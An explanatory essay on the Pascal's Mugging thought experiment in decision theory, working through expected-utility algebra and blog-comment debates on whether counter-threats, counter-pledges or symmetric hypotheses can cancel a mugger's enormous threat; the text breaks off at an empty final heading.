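# Counter-muggings and counter-pledges as answers to Pascal's Mugging

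## What is Pascal's Mugging, and what would have to be cancelled?

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and claims that an enormous number of lives, or an enormous reward, depends on whether he gets it. He offers no proof, and his victim thinks he is almost certainly lying. Yet an agent that weighs outcomes by their probabilities seems bound to pay, because the stranger can always name a stake large enough to outweigh the low probability that he is telling the truth. Paying looks absurd to most people, and the puzzle is to find where the reasoning goes wrong.

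One group of answers accepts the reasoning but looks for a consideration against paying that is about as large as the mugger's threat, such as a second threat, a pledge or a bare possibility. Whether any of these can cancel the case for paying depends on exactly what that case consists of.

The reasoning comes from expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the theory into three parts: a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is; a probability function, which gives each possible event a number between 0 and 1; and a norm for combining the two. The norm is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, add up the products, and prefer the act with the larger total.

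EU(act) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome given the act) × u(outcome)

A lottery ticket with a 0.5 chance of $100, a 0.2 chance of $200 and a 0.3 chance of $300 is worth 50 + 40 + 90, or $180, to someone who values every dollar equally. Expected utility theory requires each utility to be finite, but it doesn't require a largest one. Someone who thinks twice as many deaths are always twice as bad has an unbounded utility function, and the mugger targets this kind of agent.

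The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that because eternal life with God is infinitely valuable, any nonzero chance that God exists is reason enough to wager on it. The stakes in Pascal's Mugging are very large but finite, so doubts about whether infinite value makes sense do not apply to it.

### The threat

The case first appeared under its present name in *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. A mugger demands five dollars and says that if he does not get them, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. For this to be true, our world has to be a computer simulation, the larger world that runs it has to be able to run simulations of any finite size, and the mugger has to be in contact with someone in that larger world.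 Yudkowsky grants that all this is far less likely than the few words of the threat suggest.

The arrows are Knuth's up-arrow notation, a way of writing numbers too big for ordinary exponents (Yudkowsky typed them as carets, 3^^^^3). One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. This is already far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3), and there is no helpful way to picture a number that large.

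Yudkowsky used the Solomonoff prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, to explain why the absurdity of the threat doesn't simply outweigh its size. A prior is the probability a hypothesis has before any evidence. Under the Solomonoff prior, this probability depends on the length, in binary digits, of the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis. A program of K digits gives a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra digit halves it. The program's running time and memory use don't affect the probability, so a short program that produces a gigantic number is not penalized for the number's size.

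Suppose that describing a mugger who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes ten more binary digits than describing one who threatens 3↑↑↑3. The bigger threat is then about a thousand times less likely, but its victims are more numerous by a factor too large to write down. Yudkowsky illustrates a much smaller probability with a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters, a few million, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still leaves, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. Even a tower of four threes, which is incomparably shorter than the mugger's, has some 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by the same fraction would remove only about one digit in a million.

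Some of the first readers to comment on the post thought this was rigged. One objected that if we are free to imagine a stake of 3↑↑↑↑3, we are just as free to imagine a probability of one in 3↑↑↑↑3. The reply in the thread was that an agent can't choose its probabilities to suit itself. They have to come from some procedure, and the standard one doesn't give such a short hypothesis a probability anywhere near that small. This reply is good as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend on the prior. An agent whose probabilities fell in proportion to the number of people threatened would be safe, but it would need a reason for those probabilities other than wanting to keep its five dollars.

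The problem does not depend on up-arrow notation. The mathematician Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of it with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved a more general result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He considered an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. Each probability is at least as high as a floor that a computer could calculate from the hypothesis's place in a list of programs. De Blanc then constructed a series of hypotheses whose payoffs grow like the largest output obtainable from the first n programs on the list. That quantity exceeds every computable function infinitely often, so it also outpaces the fall of the floor. If utility is unbounded and computable, infinitely many of these hypotheses have a utility that, multiplied by its probability, is at least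 1 in absolute value. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the argument to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. Neither proof is about muggers specifically, but they show that a prior of this kind will not always shrink fast enough on its own to keep up with the stakes.

Yudkowsky raised the case as a worry about AI. A person would dismiss the mugger, but a machine that calculated in this way might give a tiny chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths more weight than everything else, including the fate of the Earth.

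### The promise

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the case into a short dialogue and replaced the threat with a promise. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal double the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines, and declines again when the offer rises to ten times the contents. When asked how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand. The mugger then offers two thousand times the contents, which at those odds gives Pascal an expected return of twice what he hands over.

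Pascal sensibly becomes less confident of being repaid as the promised sum grows. He estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting 100 livres back for the 10 in his wallet, and he thinks a return of 20,000 is much less likely because he doubts that the mugger has so much money.

The mugger gets round the answer by changing his question. He now claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, able to confer any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers *and* will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal has now committed himself to a probability before hearing the promise, so the mugger only has to name a big enough one. Pascal has also agreed that his utility is unbounded, that it adds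 up happy days one by one, and that he neither dislikes risk for its own sake nor cares less about more distant days.

The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, or 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be an even bet, because 10¹⁶ Utils at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ are worth 1 Util in expectation. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. That is 10¹⁸ Utils, worth 100 in expectation, so after subtracting the wallet Pascal stands to gain 99, which the mugger calls "nearly 100 Utils". Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics. He has some doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

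Bostrom needs no up-arrows, since at Pascal's odds any promise above 10 quadrillion happy days is enough. But his Pascal assigns a single probability to promises of every size, which a more careful victim could refuse to do. Yudkowsky's version lets the probability fall as the stake rises, but under the Solomonoff prior it doesn't fall fast enough to offset the larger stake.

### The rule for paying

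Both stories come down to the same small piece of algebra. Let N be the number of lives in the mugger's threat, and let c be what paying costs the agent, measured in the same units, so that five dollars counts as some fraction of a life. To keep things simple, suppose the threatened harm either happens in full or does not happen at all. It might happen whichever way the agent chooses, so it has two probabilities, one for each choice:

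EU(pay) = −c − P(harm if it pays) × N

EU(refuse) = −P(harm if it refuses) × N

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of paying:

EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = [P(harm if it refuses) − P(harm if it pays)] × N − c

Call the quantity in square brackets p. The agent does better by paying when pN is greater than c, and by refusing when pN is less than c. The same rule applies to a promise, except that N is the size of the reward and p is how much paying raises the probability of the reward.

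Here p is the probability that the people die if the agent refuses, minus the probability that they die if it pays. Reading p as the probability that the mugger is telling the truth causes a good deal of confusion. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014), an earlier entry in the same encyclopedia, defines expected utility by weighting each outcome by the probability that the act will lead to it. An agent might therefore be quite worried about simulators who kill people and still have no reason to pay. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in a million that 10⁴⁰ simulated people will die, and that this chance is the same whether or not the mugger gets his money. The expected death toll is then 10³⁴, but p is zero, so paying the five dollars would not reduce it.

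Almost immediately, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Typing QWERTYUIOP might cause untold suffering in some world outside our own, but people type it anyway because they know of no reason why typing it should do more harm than not typing it. Another commenter answered that the mugger's case is different because he has made a threat, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The sign of p depends on that answer. Without some such link between the threat and what follows, the mugger's words would give the agent no more reason to pay than to refuse.

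In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal is asked only how likely the reward of happy days is if he hands over the wallet. He never considers how likely that reward is if he keeps the wallet. The figure of 99 Utils is right only if this second probability is zero or negligible compared with 10⁻¹⁶.

Because 3↑↑↑↑3 is too large to calculate with, the example from here on uses smaller numbers. Suppose a charity could save one life for every 5,000 dollars it received, so that five dollars is worth c = 0.001 of a life. Let N = 10⁴⁰ be the number of lives threatened, and let p = 10⁻²⁰ be the amount by which the agent thinks refusing raises the probability of the massacre. The expected loss from refusing is then pN = 10²⁰ lives, compared with 0.001 of a life from paying, so the agent pays. It would keep the money only if p were below c/N = 10⁻⁴³, which is smaller than its actual p by a factor of 10²³.

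### What could stand on the other side

Most proposed solutions alter one of the theory's three parts by capping utility, shrinking the probabilities, or giving up the norm of multiplying and adding. Cancellation is more conservative. It keeps all three parts and the 10²⁰ lives, but adds a term the mugger left out, an expected loss from *paying*. In the running example, that loss would also have to be about 10²⁰ lives.

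The idea of cancellation is familiar from replies to Pascal's Wager. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. He thought this easily answered the Wager, because the rewards are all supposed to be infinite and there is little to distinguish one infinity from another. But the stakes in Pascal's Mugging are finite. If the probabilities on the two sides differ at all, he pointed out, a stake of 3↑↑↑↑3 makes even a minute difference dominate the whole decision.

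The literature on the mugging contains three things that might supply the missing term, and they are easily confused. A counter-mugging is an actual threat by a second agent to do comparable harm if the mugger gets his money. A counter-pledge is a standing public promise, made before any particular mugger appears, to punish those who pay muggers or reward those who refuse. Merely possible muggers are agents whom nobody has met or heard from but who might, for all anyone knows, reward a refusal or punish a payment. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, appeal to these possible muggers when they insist that Pascal must also weigh what may happen if he declines.

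## How is a counter-mugging supposed to work?

A counter-mugger gives an agent that would have paid to prevent one massacre a reason to fear that paying will bring on another.

One reader tried a counter-mugging in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, writing "I'm hereby anti-mugging you all." The commenter promised that if anyone there gave in to a Pascal's Mugging, they would do something much worse than whatever the mugger had threatened. Another participant published a more careful version as a separate post. This poster threatened to slowly torture 3↑↑↑↑3 minds to death, or a suitably higher number if the mugger had plausibly named one, if anyone knowingly accepted a mugger's trade. The poster claimed to have at least as much computing power as any such mugger and asked for nothing in return.

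A pledge with a fixed number would fail against any mugger who named a bigger one, so the poster's number adjusts to the mugger's. The poster boasts about computing power to make the counter-threat as believable as the original. The poster also exempts people who don't know the puzzle, since the threat can deter only people who have heard of it, and those who know the puzzle are the most likely to have heard of it.

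The replies were mostly about whether the idea was new. One said Yudkowsky had made a similar proposal on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he first published the puzzle. After finding an earlier version, the poster remarked that one obvious problem was that the threat wasn't credible, but had yet to see a satisfying counter-argument.

Lack of credibility alone is not enough to dismiss the counter-threat, because the mugger's threat isn't credible either. The counter-threat would be weaker if it were less credible than the mugger's, but how much weaker would depend on the expected-value calculation.

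### The rule for two threats

Let M be the number of lives in the rival's threat, and let q be how much likelier the rival's harm is if the agent pays than if it refuses. The rival adds one term to the earlier rule:

EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = pN − qM − c

The agent should pay when pN − qM is greater than c. This assumes that the mugger and the rival threaten different people, so that the two harms add. Their stories don't have to be independent, because the expected losses add in the same way even if both stories depend on the same unlikely fact, such as our world being a simulation. Since M measures harm in units of lives, a rival who threatens torture can reach a given M with fewer victims than one who threatens a quick death.

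In the running example, N is 10⁴⁰, p is 10⁻²⁰ and c is 0.001 of a life. Suppose a rival matches the mugger exactly, with M = N and q = p. Then pN and qM are both 10²⁰, so they cancel. Only the loss of the five dollars remains, so the agent refuses. It would also refuse if the stake on each side were 3↑↑↑↑3, because the two terms cancel whatever the size of N.

In its strongest form, the proposal doesn't require the agent to change how it calculates or to declare the mugger's story impossible. The agent keeps its money simply because five dollars are worth having.

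There is also some reason to expect p and q to be close. The mugger's story is improbable mostly because of its background, a simulated world with a powerful outsider in contact with it. The rival's story needs the same background, and if that background is true, a second outsider is not much more surprising than the first. Suppose the agent gives the background a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and thinks that, if it is true, each speaker has a one in a hundred chance of being an outsider who will do exactly as he says. Then p and q are both 10⁻²⁰, and any doubts specific to the rival would lower only his one in a hundred chance.

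Even a perfect match cancels only the difference in expected utility between paying and refusing, so the expected deaths remain. The table shows this for the simplest case, in which the mugger kills only if the agent refuses and the rival acts only on what he has said. The figures are expected utilities, measured in lives.

| Situation | If the agent pays | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Mugger alone | −0.001 | −10²⁰ |
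| Mugger, plus an equal threat against paying | −10²⁰ − 0.001 | −10²⁰ |
| Mugger, plus an equal reward for refusing | −0.001 | 0 |

In the second row the agent keeps its five dollars, but its best option is now much worse. With the mugger alone, it could have paid the five dollars and lost the equivalent of a thousandth of a life. Now it expects to lose 10²⁰ lives whatever it does. By the agent's own reckoning, the counter-mugger has done far more damage than the mugger could have done by taking its money, so it should have wanted the counter-mugger to keep quiet. Whether a counter-threat can do better depends on who makes it and when.

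### A rival, a pledge or a reward

In the simplest counter-mugging, a rival stands beside the mugger and threatens a massacre if the agent pays. The agent hears both threats and knows the rival can see whether it pays. It then only has to believe that paying would raise the chance of the rival's massacre about as much as refusing would raise the chance of the mugger's.

However, a second mugger cancels the first one's threat only if he objects to the payment itself. One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* imagined a victim with twenty dollars who meets two robbers at once, each demanding ten. One has a home-made single-shot pistol. The other seems to be unarmed but claims to have a friend nearby with a sniper's rifle. The victim can pay both, though he would then have to walk home through a bad part of town instead of taking the bus. Both threats count in favour of paying, and the robbers compete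 only for his money.

An agent has more to doubt when the threat is a standing pledge to punish payers. The agent must have heard of the pledge; otherwise the pledger is just one of many people who, as far as the agent knows, might punish a payment. It must also think that the pledger will learn about this particular payment, still be able to respond, and bother to do so. Each doubt lowers q. If the agent is otherwise as sure of the pledger as of the mugger, but gives the pledger an even chance of hearing about the payment, q is half of p.

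A critic of the "anti-mugging" made a similar complaint. The threat was generic and sounded half-hearted, and its author would somehow have to know about muggings everywhere, so it was likely to be much less credible than a specific threat made in person. The critic added that threatening something "much" worse wouldn't make up for this unless "much" stood for one of the absurd numbers that muggers use. The rule supports this point, since M has to be a thousand times N to balance the two sides if q is a thousandth of p. The anti-mugger answered that the threat was universal rather than generic, and that being found out was too great a risk for readers to take. This reply repeats the mugger's own argument that a large stake makes up for a small probability.

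A pledge is made before the mugger arrives, so it could deter him in a way that a rival who turns up after the threat can't. Several commenters worried that a policy of paying would attract more muggers. One wrote that if tiny threats could dominate someone's decisions, anyone could "yank my chain" with a few unfounded claims and big enough numbers. Another thought such a policy might do very great harm by interfering with the response to a *real*, though unlikely, threat of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. If everyone knew about the pledge, it could discourage such muggers, because a mugger who expected the agent to refuse would have no reason to make the threat. The agent would then face neither massacre.

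But this benefit depends on the mugger's beliefs as well as the agent's. He has to know about the pledge and think the agent takes it seriously enough to refuse. If he gets this wrong and makes his threat anyway, the second row of the table applies.

A pledge to reward refusers leaves the agent much better off. The rule has the same form, except that M is now the number of lives the pledger will save and q is how much more likely the rescue is if the agent refuses. In expectation, refusing loses 10²⁰ lives because of the mugger and saves 10²⁰ because of the pledger, so the third row of the table comes to zero.

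For this to work, the agent has to give a life gained as much weight as a life lost. Many agents wouldn't give new happy people that much weight. The Pascal of Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* would, because he adds up happy days one by one. For the other agents, the pledger could promise to rescue people who are already in danger.

Offering rewards raises separate problems. Someone who makes a threat has nothing more to do once people obey, but someone who offers a reward has to deliver it every time people respond. Almost everybody already refuses such muggers, so the pledger would have to hand out a great many rewards. The offer would also be easy to abuse, because an agent that believed in it could ask a friend to make an obviously empty threat, refuse him, and collect an expected 10²⁰ lives. To rule out staged muggings, the pledger would have to judge which muggers were sincere.

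One commenter in the same thread combined punishment and reward. After becoming a god, the commenter would be tempted to make threats and offers like the mugger's but secretly reverse the consequences, torturing people only if the victim paid and creating a heaven only for those who turned the offer down. This is an odd sort of counter-pledge, because the god would be posing as the mugger. It affects p in the rule, not q, because the more the agent suspects that the mugger is such a god, the less reason it has to think that paying him will prevent any deaths. The commenter also has no such powers yet, so the agent has to believe both that the commenter will become a god and that they will then carry out the plan.

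### When one threat is more believable

All of these arrangements rely on q being large enough, and the running example shows how little q can fall below the mugger's probability. Suppose the stakes are still equal at 10⁴⁰ lives, but the agent finds the rival half as believable as the mugger, so that q is 5 × 10⁻²¹. The rival then accounts for 5 × 10¹⁹ expected lives and the mugger for 10²⁰. This halves the case for paying, but the agent still pays, because the remaining 5 × 10¹⁹ expected lives far outweigh the thousandth of a life that refusing would save.

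That is why credibility matters so much here. In most decisions, a consideration half as strong as its opposite would make the choice closer. But a counter-mugging that cancels only half the expected value of the mugger's offer doesn't help, because the remaining half is still worth vastly more than the five dollars. Even with a much smaller shortfall, paying the mugger would still have the higher expected value.

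Now suppose the agent finds the rival twice as believable as the mugger, so that q is 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The expected loss is 2 × 10²⁰ lives if the agent pays and 10²⁰ if it refuses. The agent therefore refuses, which is enough if the only goal was for it to keep its five dollars. But the money matters no more to this decision than it did when the mugger was alone. The agent refuses because the rival's threat outweighs the mugger's, and it would also have refused if the mugger had asked for a cent.

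The rival in the original post wanted nothing for himself or herself, but a rival could also demand money. Suppose the rival says the 10⁴⁰ people will die unless the agent both refuses the mugger and pays the rival. If the agent thinks the rival is as likely to keep to these terms as to the old ones, refusing the mugger and paying the rival leaves an expected loss of 10²⁰ lives plus the rival's fee. Paying the mugger instead leaves a loss of 2 × 10²⁰ lives, and refusing both leaves 3 × 10²⁰. The agent should therefore prefer paying the rival to paying the mugger as long as the fee is worth less than about 10²⁰ lives. At 5,000 dollars a life, the agent should be willing to pay up to about 5 × 10²³ dollars to avoid a five-dollar mugging.

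### Whom a counter-threat can deter

A counter-threat makes no difference to most people's decisions, because they would keep the money anyway. In the running example, this includes anyone whose p is below 10⁻⁴³ and anyone who ignores threats of this kind on principle. A counter-threat can change the decision only of an agent that would otherwise have paid, and it does so by exploiting the same weakness as the mugger.

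One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* threatened to create an amount of "disutility" given by an up-arrow number with nineteen arrows unless at least five people upvoted the comment within a day. A follow-up comment observed that Pascal's Mugging didn't seem to work. Someone replied that of course it didn't work on humans, and that the question was whether it *should*. That reply is fair, and it applies equally to the counter-threat. The critic who wanted a bigger number in the anti-mugging was not frightened by it either, and suggested the change only so that the threat would work on hypothetical people who are vulnerable to such threats.

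Yudkowsky's imagined AI is vulnerable in this way, but a counter-threat would be a strange way to protect it. The counter-threat would work only if the AI kept giving weight to unsupported claims about vast numbers of deaths, which would leave it vulnerable to the next such claim. One commenter "neutralized" the anti-mugging by suggesting another agent who likes messing with people and arranges an opposite change whenever someone acts on a tiny chance of a vast change in utility.

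Another reader asked the anti-mugger whether the threat covered people who gave in to the anti-mugging. The threat needed to exempt them, because a person who turns a mugger away for fear of the anti-mugger has also acted on a tiny probability of an enormous harm, which is what the anti-mugger had promised to punish. The answer in the thread was that the threat applied to ordinary muggings and not to "metamuggings".

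## How exactly must the two sides match, and does the mugger's word tip them?

A rival who threatens as many lives as the mugger cancels his threat only if the agent finds the two threats almost equally likely. How nearly equal follows from the rule for two threats, on which the agent pays if pN − qM > c. With equal stakes, M is the same as N, and dividing through by N gives:

pay if p − q > c/N

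The threats cancel closely enough for the five dollars to determine the choice only if p and q differ by at most c/N. If they differ by more, the choice depends on which threat is likelier.

In the running example c is 0.001 of a life and N is 10⁴⁰, so c/N is 10⁻⁴³. Any two numbers as small as p and q look close, so it is more useful to compare this margin with p, which is 10⁻²⁰. The margin is one part in 10²³ of p, so the two probabilities have to agree to about 23 significant digits. One part in 10²³ of the Earth's mass is roughly the mass of one adult.

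| How far q falls short of p | Expected lives still in favour of paying | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a thousand | 10¹⁷ | Pays |
| One part in a million | 10¹⁴ | Pays |
| One part in 10²⁰ | 1 | Pays |
| One part in 10²³ | 0.001 | Has no preference |
| One part in 10²⁴ | 0.0001 | Refuses |

Even with a gap of only one part in a million, at 5,000 dollars a life, the mugger could ask for up to 5 × 10¹⁷ dollars before the price mattered. That is thousands of times the world's annual economic output.

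Bigger stakes narrow the margin further. If both speakers threatened 10⁵⁰ lives and the agent believed them as much as before, p and q would have to agree to 33 digits. For a stake of 3↑↑↑↑3, the number of matching digits required is itself too large to write out. One commenter under Yudkowsky's *Pascal’s Mugging* thought magic powers so improbable that the mugger's words made an insignificant difference, but wondered, "or is an insignificant difference even possible?" It is possible with 10⁴⁰ lives, but the difference has to be smaller than 10⁻⁴³. If the stakes are unequal, the agent compares pN with qM, and those products must still lie within a thousandth of a life of each other.

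### Could the two sides tie exactly?

With these figures, cancellation would be hopeless if the agent had to measure p and q separately and rely on luck for them to match. But people do hold exactly equal probabilities without measuring anything. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives heads and tails a probability of exactly one half each, because nothing she knows favours either side. Probabilities tied in this way would stay equal at any stake. The agent would need to have no reason at all for telling the two sides apart, but it wouldn't need to be precise.

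Several of Yudkowsky's first readers thought the mugger's threat was like the coin. They set the threat against its own reverse, the hypothesis that the same mugger will kill the people if the agent *pays*, so they didn't need a rival. Let a be the probability that he kills them only if the agent refuses, and b the probability that he kills them only if it pays. A mugger who would do the same thing either way gives the agent no reason to choose, so p is a − b. If a and b are equal, p is zero, and the agent keeps its five dollars however many people the mugger mentions.

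Tom McCabe, the commenter who had brought up typing QWERTYUIOP, held that the two possibilities cancel because there is no "entanglement" between the act and the deaths, meaning no link that would make either possibility more likely than the other. A commenter known in the thread only as Michael added that the reversed hypothesis is as complex as the original and the same evidence supports it, so nothing has broken the symmetry. Someone in the thread also asked how a calculation could arrive at a difference "starting with zero data". An AI can't observe any connection between typing QWERTYUIOP and 3↑↑↑↑3 people outside the world it knows, so on this view it has no data from which to calculate a difference.

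Yudkowsky asked what would happen if an AI actually did the calculation. It would assess the complexity of each hypothesis "without desiring that they come out exactly equal", and he saw no reason to assume they would. Even if the difference were only 2 to the power of minus a googolplex (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), multiplying a stake of 3↑↑↑↑3 by it would leave the stake almost as large.

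The Solomonoff prior makes his worry concrete. A program for the threat and a program for its reverse might differ only in that one has "if paid" and the other "if not paid". Program lengths are whole numbers, so the two can be exactly equal, which would make the hypotheses equally likely. But if "not" takes up one extra binary digit, the longer hypothesis is only half as likely as the shorter one. Under this rule, no smaller difference in probability is possible. If the likelier hypothesis has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, one digit leaves a net 5 × 10¹⁹ expected lives on its side, and which hypothesis is likelier could depend on the programming language the agent uses to measure the lengths. Michael may still be right that the lengths match, but he would need an argument for it that doesn't depend on wanting to keep the five dollars.

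Another commenter doubted that the AI would ever finish. They thought it would have to consider every equally complex hypothesis before it could act, and so would become "a brick, with a progress bar" that never visibly moved. Someone replied that such an AI at least wouldn't give anyone five dollars, but it wouldn't do anything else either. If it stopped the calculation early in order to act, it would have compared only the hypotheses it had reached by then, which seems to make an exact tie less likely.

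Andrew, one of the more persistent critics in the thread, did not believe in exact cancellation, although his argument can look like a version of it. He complained that Yudkowsky had made up all the numbers and then assumed that the difference had to favour paying. He said that anyone who allows such huge stakes must also allow that they may have "got the sign wrong". He compared the mugger to a man with a bomb in a school. Andrew would let the police judge whether giving the man five dollars made him more or less likely to set the fuse, and he thought it wrong to assume beforehand that paying could only help.

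"Let the differential be negative," Yudkowsky replied. "Same problem." An agent that thinks paying is slightly more dangerous than refusing will rightly keep its own money, but it will also go to unreasonable lengths to stop anyone else from paying. Suppose a is about 10⁻²⁰ and b exceeds it by one part in a million. The agent now expects 10¹⁴ more deaths if the mugger gets his five dollars. If a bystander offered to pay, the agent would spend everything it had, and everything it could steal, to stop her. Andrew was right that the sign of the differential is open, but whichever sign the agent settled on, the mugger's story would still control what it does.

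### Would a tie last?

Yudkowsky returned to the subject years later in a LessWrong comment under Pentashagon's *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (2013). Another commenter, Kindly, had pointed out that nobody needs a mugger to think up hypotheses on which some odd act leads to a ridiculously good outcome. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the real core of the problem. He had deleted a nearby comment which claimed that opposite hypotheses ought to cancel. He saw no reason why their consequences should cancel down to the last of an immense number of decimal places, or why they should "continue to cancel" whatever random bits of evidence the agent came across in the rest of its life.

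It is much harder for the two probabilities to stay equal than to start equal. Someone who has never seen a coin can be perfectly balanced between heads and tails, but after watching it land heads twice she will usually lean a little towards heads. For the agent facing the mugger, even a far smaller lean matters. Suppose a and b both start at exactly 10⁻²⁰, and the mugger glances at his watch. If muggers who kill when refused are one part in a million likelier to do this than muggers who kill when paid, the glance raises the expected value of paying by 10¹⁴ lives. If he then yawns, the balance may swing the other way. Whether the agent paid would depend on the sum of many small details that no sensible person would think relevant.

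Someone could make the tie permanent by adding it to the theory as an axiom. Yudkowsky considered this but thought the axiom would be false and would give the agent poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that don't match how often things turn out to be true. Even if the mugger stopped the Sun at noon, killed a thousand people after a refusal, spared a thousand after a payment, and repeated this every day for a week, an agent with the axiom would treat his next threat as no more likely than its reverse. In the same comment, Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to giving the mugger's powers a probability of zero, since no evidence could then persuade the agent that the mugger had them.

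### What the mugger's word is worth

The coin was a case of knowing nothing, but the agent knows what the mugger has said he will do. An observation is Bayesian evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Nick Tarleton, another commenter under *Pascal’s Mugging*, told McCabe and Andrew that he found it "very implausible" that the threat was "literally zero Bayesian evidence" for what the mugger threatened. He conceded that the evidence might be weak enough to remove much of the problem's force. The reply was, "Nothing could possibly be that weak."

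For a stake of 10⁴⁰ lives, if a and b are both 10⁻²⁰ before the mugger speaks, his words must be such weak evidence that they shift one against the other by no more than one part in 10²³. One commenter accepted McCabe's tie for QWERTYUIOP, because there was no evidence on either side, but thought the mugger's threat was "a shred of Bayesian evidence" and that a shred was more than enough to break the tie. Someone else suspected that even QWERTYUIOP wasn't a tie, because whoever runs the simulation might have put that particular thought into people's heads.

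Clough, however, thought the evidence was even weaker, because in his experience threats become less credible as they grow. He would worry about someone who demanded 5,000 dollars and threatened to kill one person, worry roughly a tenth as much if the threat were to kill 1,000, and ignore a threat to kill a million. Yudkowsky answered that events don't become improbable by being terrible. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and couldn't dismiss the idea just because it would kill too many people. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Clough, because he was talking about threats, which people who want money do exaggerate. But his experience mostly concerns how many people who make huge threats are lying, and it is little help in predicting what the rare truthful one would do after a refusal.

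*A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, a 2010 LessWrong post, argues more technically for giving the mugger's words little weight. Tarleton had suggested replacing "kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people" with "create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility", to avoid quibbles about whether so many people could exist. The post replies that talking about utility does little to change it. It argues that a utility function should apply to detailed descriptions of the world, and that someone's mention of a gigantic number is nowhere near enough evidence to make a world that bad worth considering. This is a good reason to think such worlds improbable, but a world in which the harm follows a refusal is about as hard to describe as one in which it follows a payment. The difficulty therefore lowers both a and b, but it doesn't keep them equal after the mugger has spoken.

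The most telling example in the 2007 thread was a mugger with a track record. The agent has met him before, always over minor things. It sometimes paid and sometimes refused, and each time he did exactly what he had said he would do. Now he makes his enormous threat. The commenter deliberately made the record cover both choices. If the agent had always paid, it would know only that he leaves people alone when he gets his money, but it has also seen him carry out his smaller threats when it refused.

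An objector replied that a man with reality-breaking powers would have better things to do than ask for spare change, so a brain disease causing compulsive lying would be a far better explanation. Someone else answered that an enormously higher probability "is not 1". The objector is surely right that the man is probably ill. But the record was evidence about whether he keeps his word, and it is still relevant in the unlikely case that his powers are real.

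An agent facing a stranger has to rely on how people behave in general. McCabe's critics had said that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. One reader objected that if the mugger really comes from outside our world, generalisations about people may not apply to him, and if he doesn't, he has begun the conversation with an outrageous lie told for profit. The reply was that a mugger from outside our world would still be a person in the sense of a thinking being. The correlation between what thinking beings say and what they do may be weaker than it is among humans, but one would expect it to be above zero.

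Another reader observed that humans seldom kill large numbers of people for no gain, and that the mugger has nothing to gain by killing anyone once the agent has refused and walked away. This makes a massacre after a refusal less likely, but not less likely than a massacre after a payment, when the mugger has what he asked for and even less reason to kill. Someone replied that people are more likely to kill when others defy them than when others obey.

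### The view that the demand counts against him

Other readers thought that the mugger's request was evidence against him. One argued that a man with such powers would probably put them to better use, and that if he would be *less* likely to make the claim were it true, then his making it is evidence that it is false. Fadeway argued similarly, in the comments under Pentashagon's post, that the mugger is less likely to be truthful the more victims he threatens, partly because few people have the power to harm a million others and partly because someone who had it would be unlikely to want five dollars.

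Hiller and Hasan put this argument in a footnote, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(powers given the mugging) = P(mugging given powers) × P(powers) ÷ [P(mugging given powers) × P(powers) + P(mugging given no powers) × P(no powers)]

The prior probability that the mugger has the powers is already very small. Hiller and Hasan also find it intuitive that someone with superpowers is much less likely to try to mug Pascal than someone without them. If they are right, a man who claims the powers and wants the wallet is less likely to have them. In their dialogue, the stranger who comes to Pascal's aid says that a Boss with such powers wouldn't need to bother with "a trifle like Pascal's wallet". They conclude, against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the mugger's testimony shouldn't make Pascal more confident in his claim.

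The argument is plausible, and it corrects the careless habit of treating any assertion as at least slight evidence for itself. An assertion supports a claim only if people are more likely to make it when the claim is true. But to decide whether to pay, the agent needs to know more than whether the claim has become less credible.

### Power and direction

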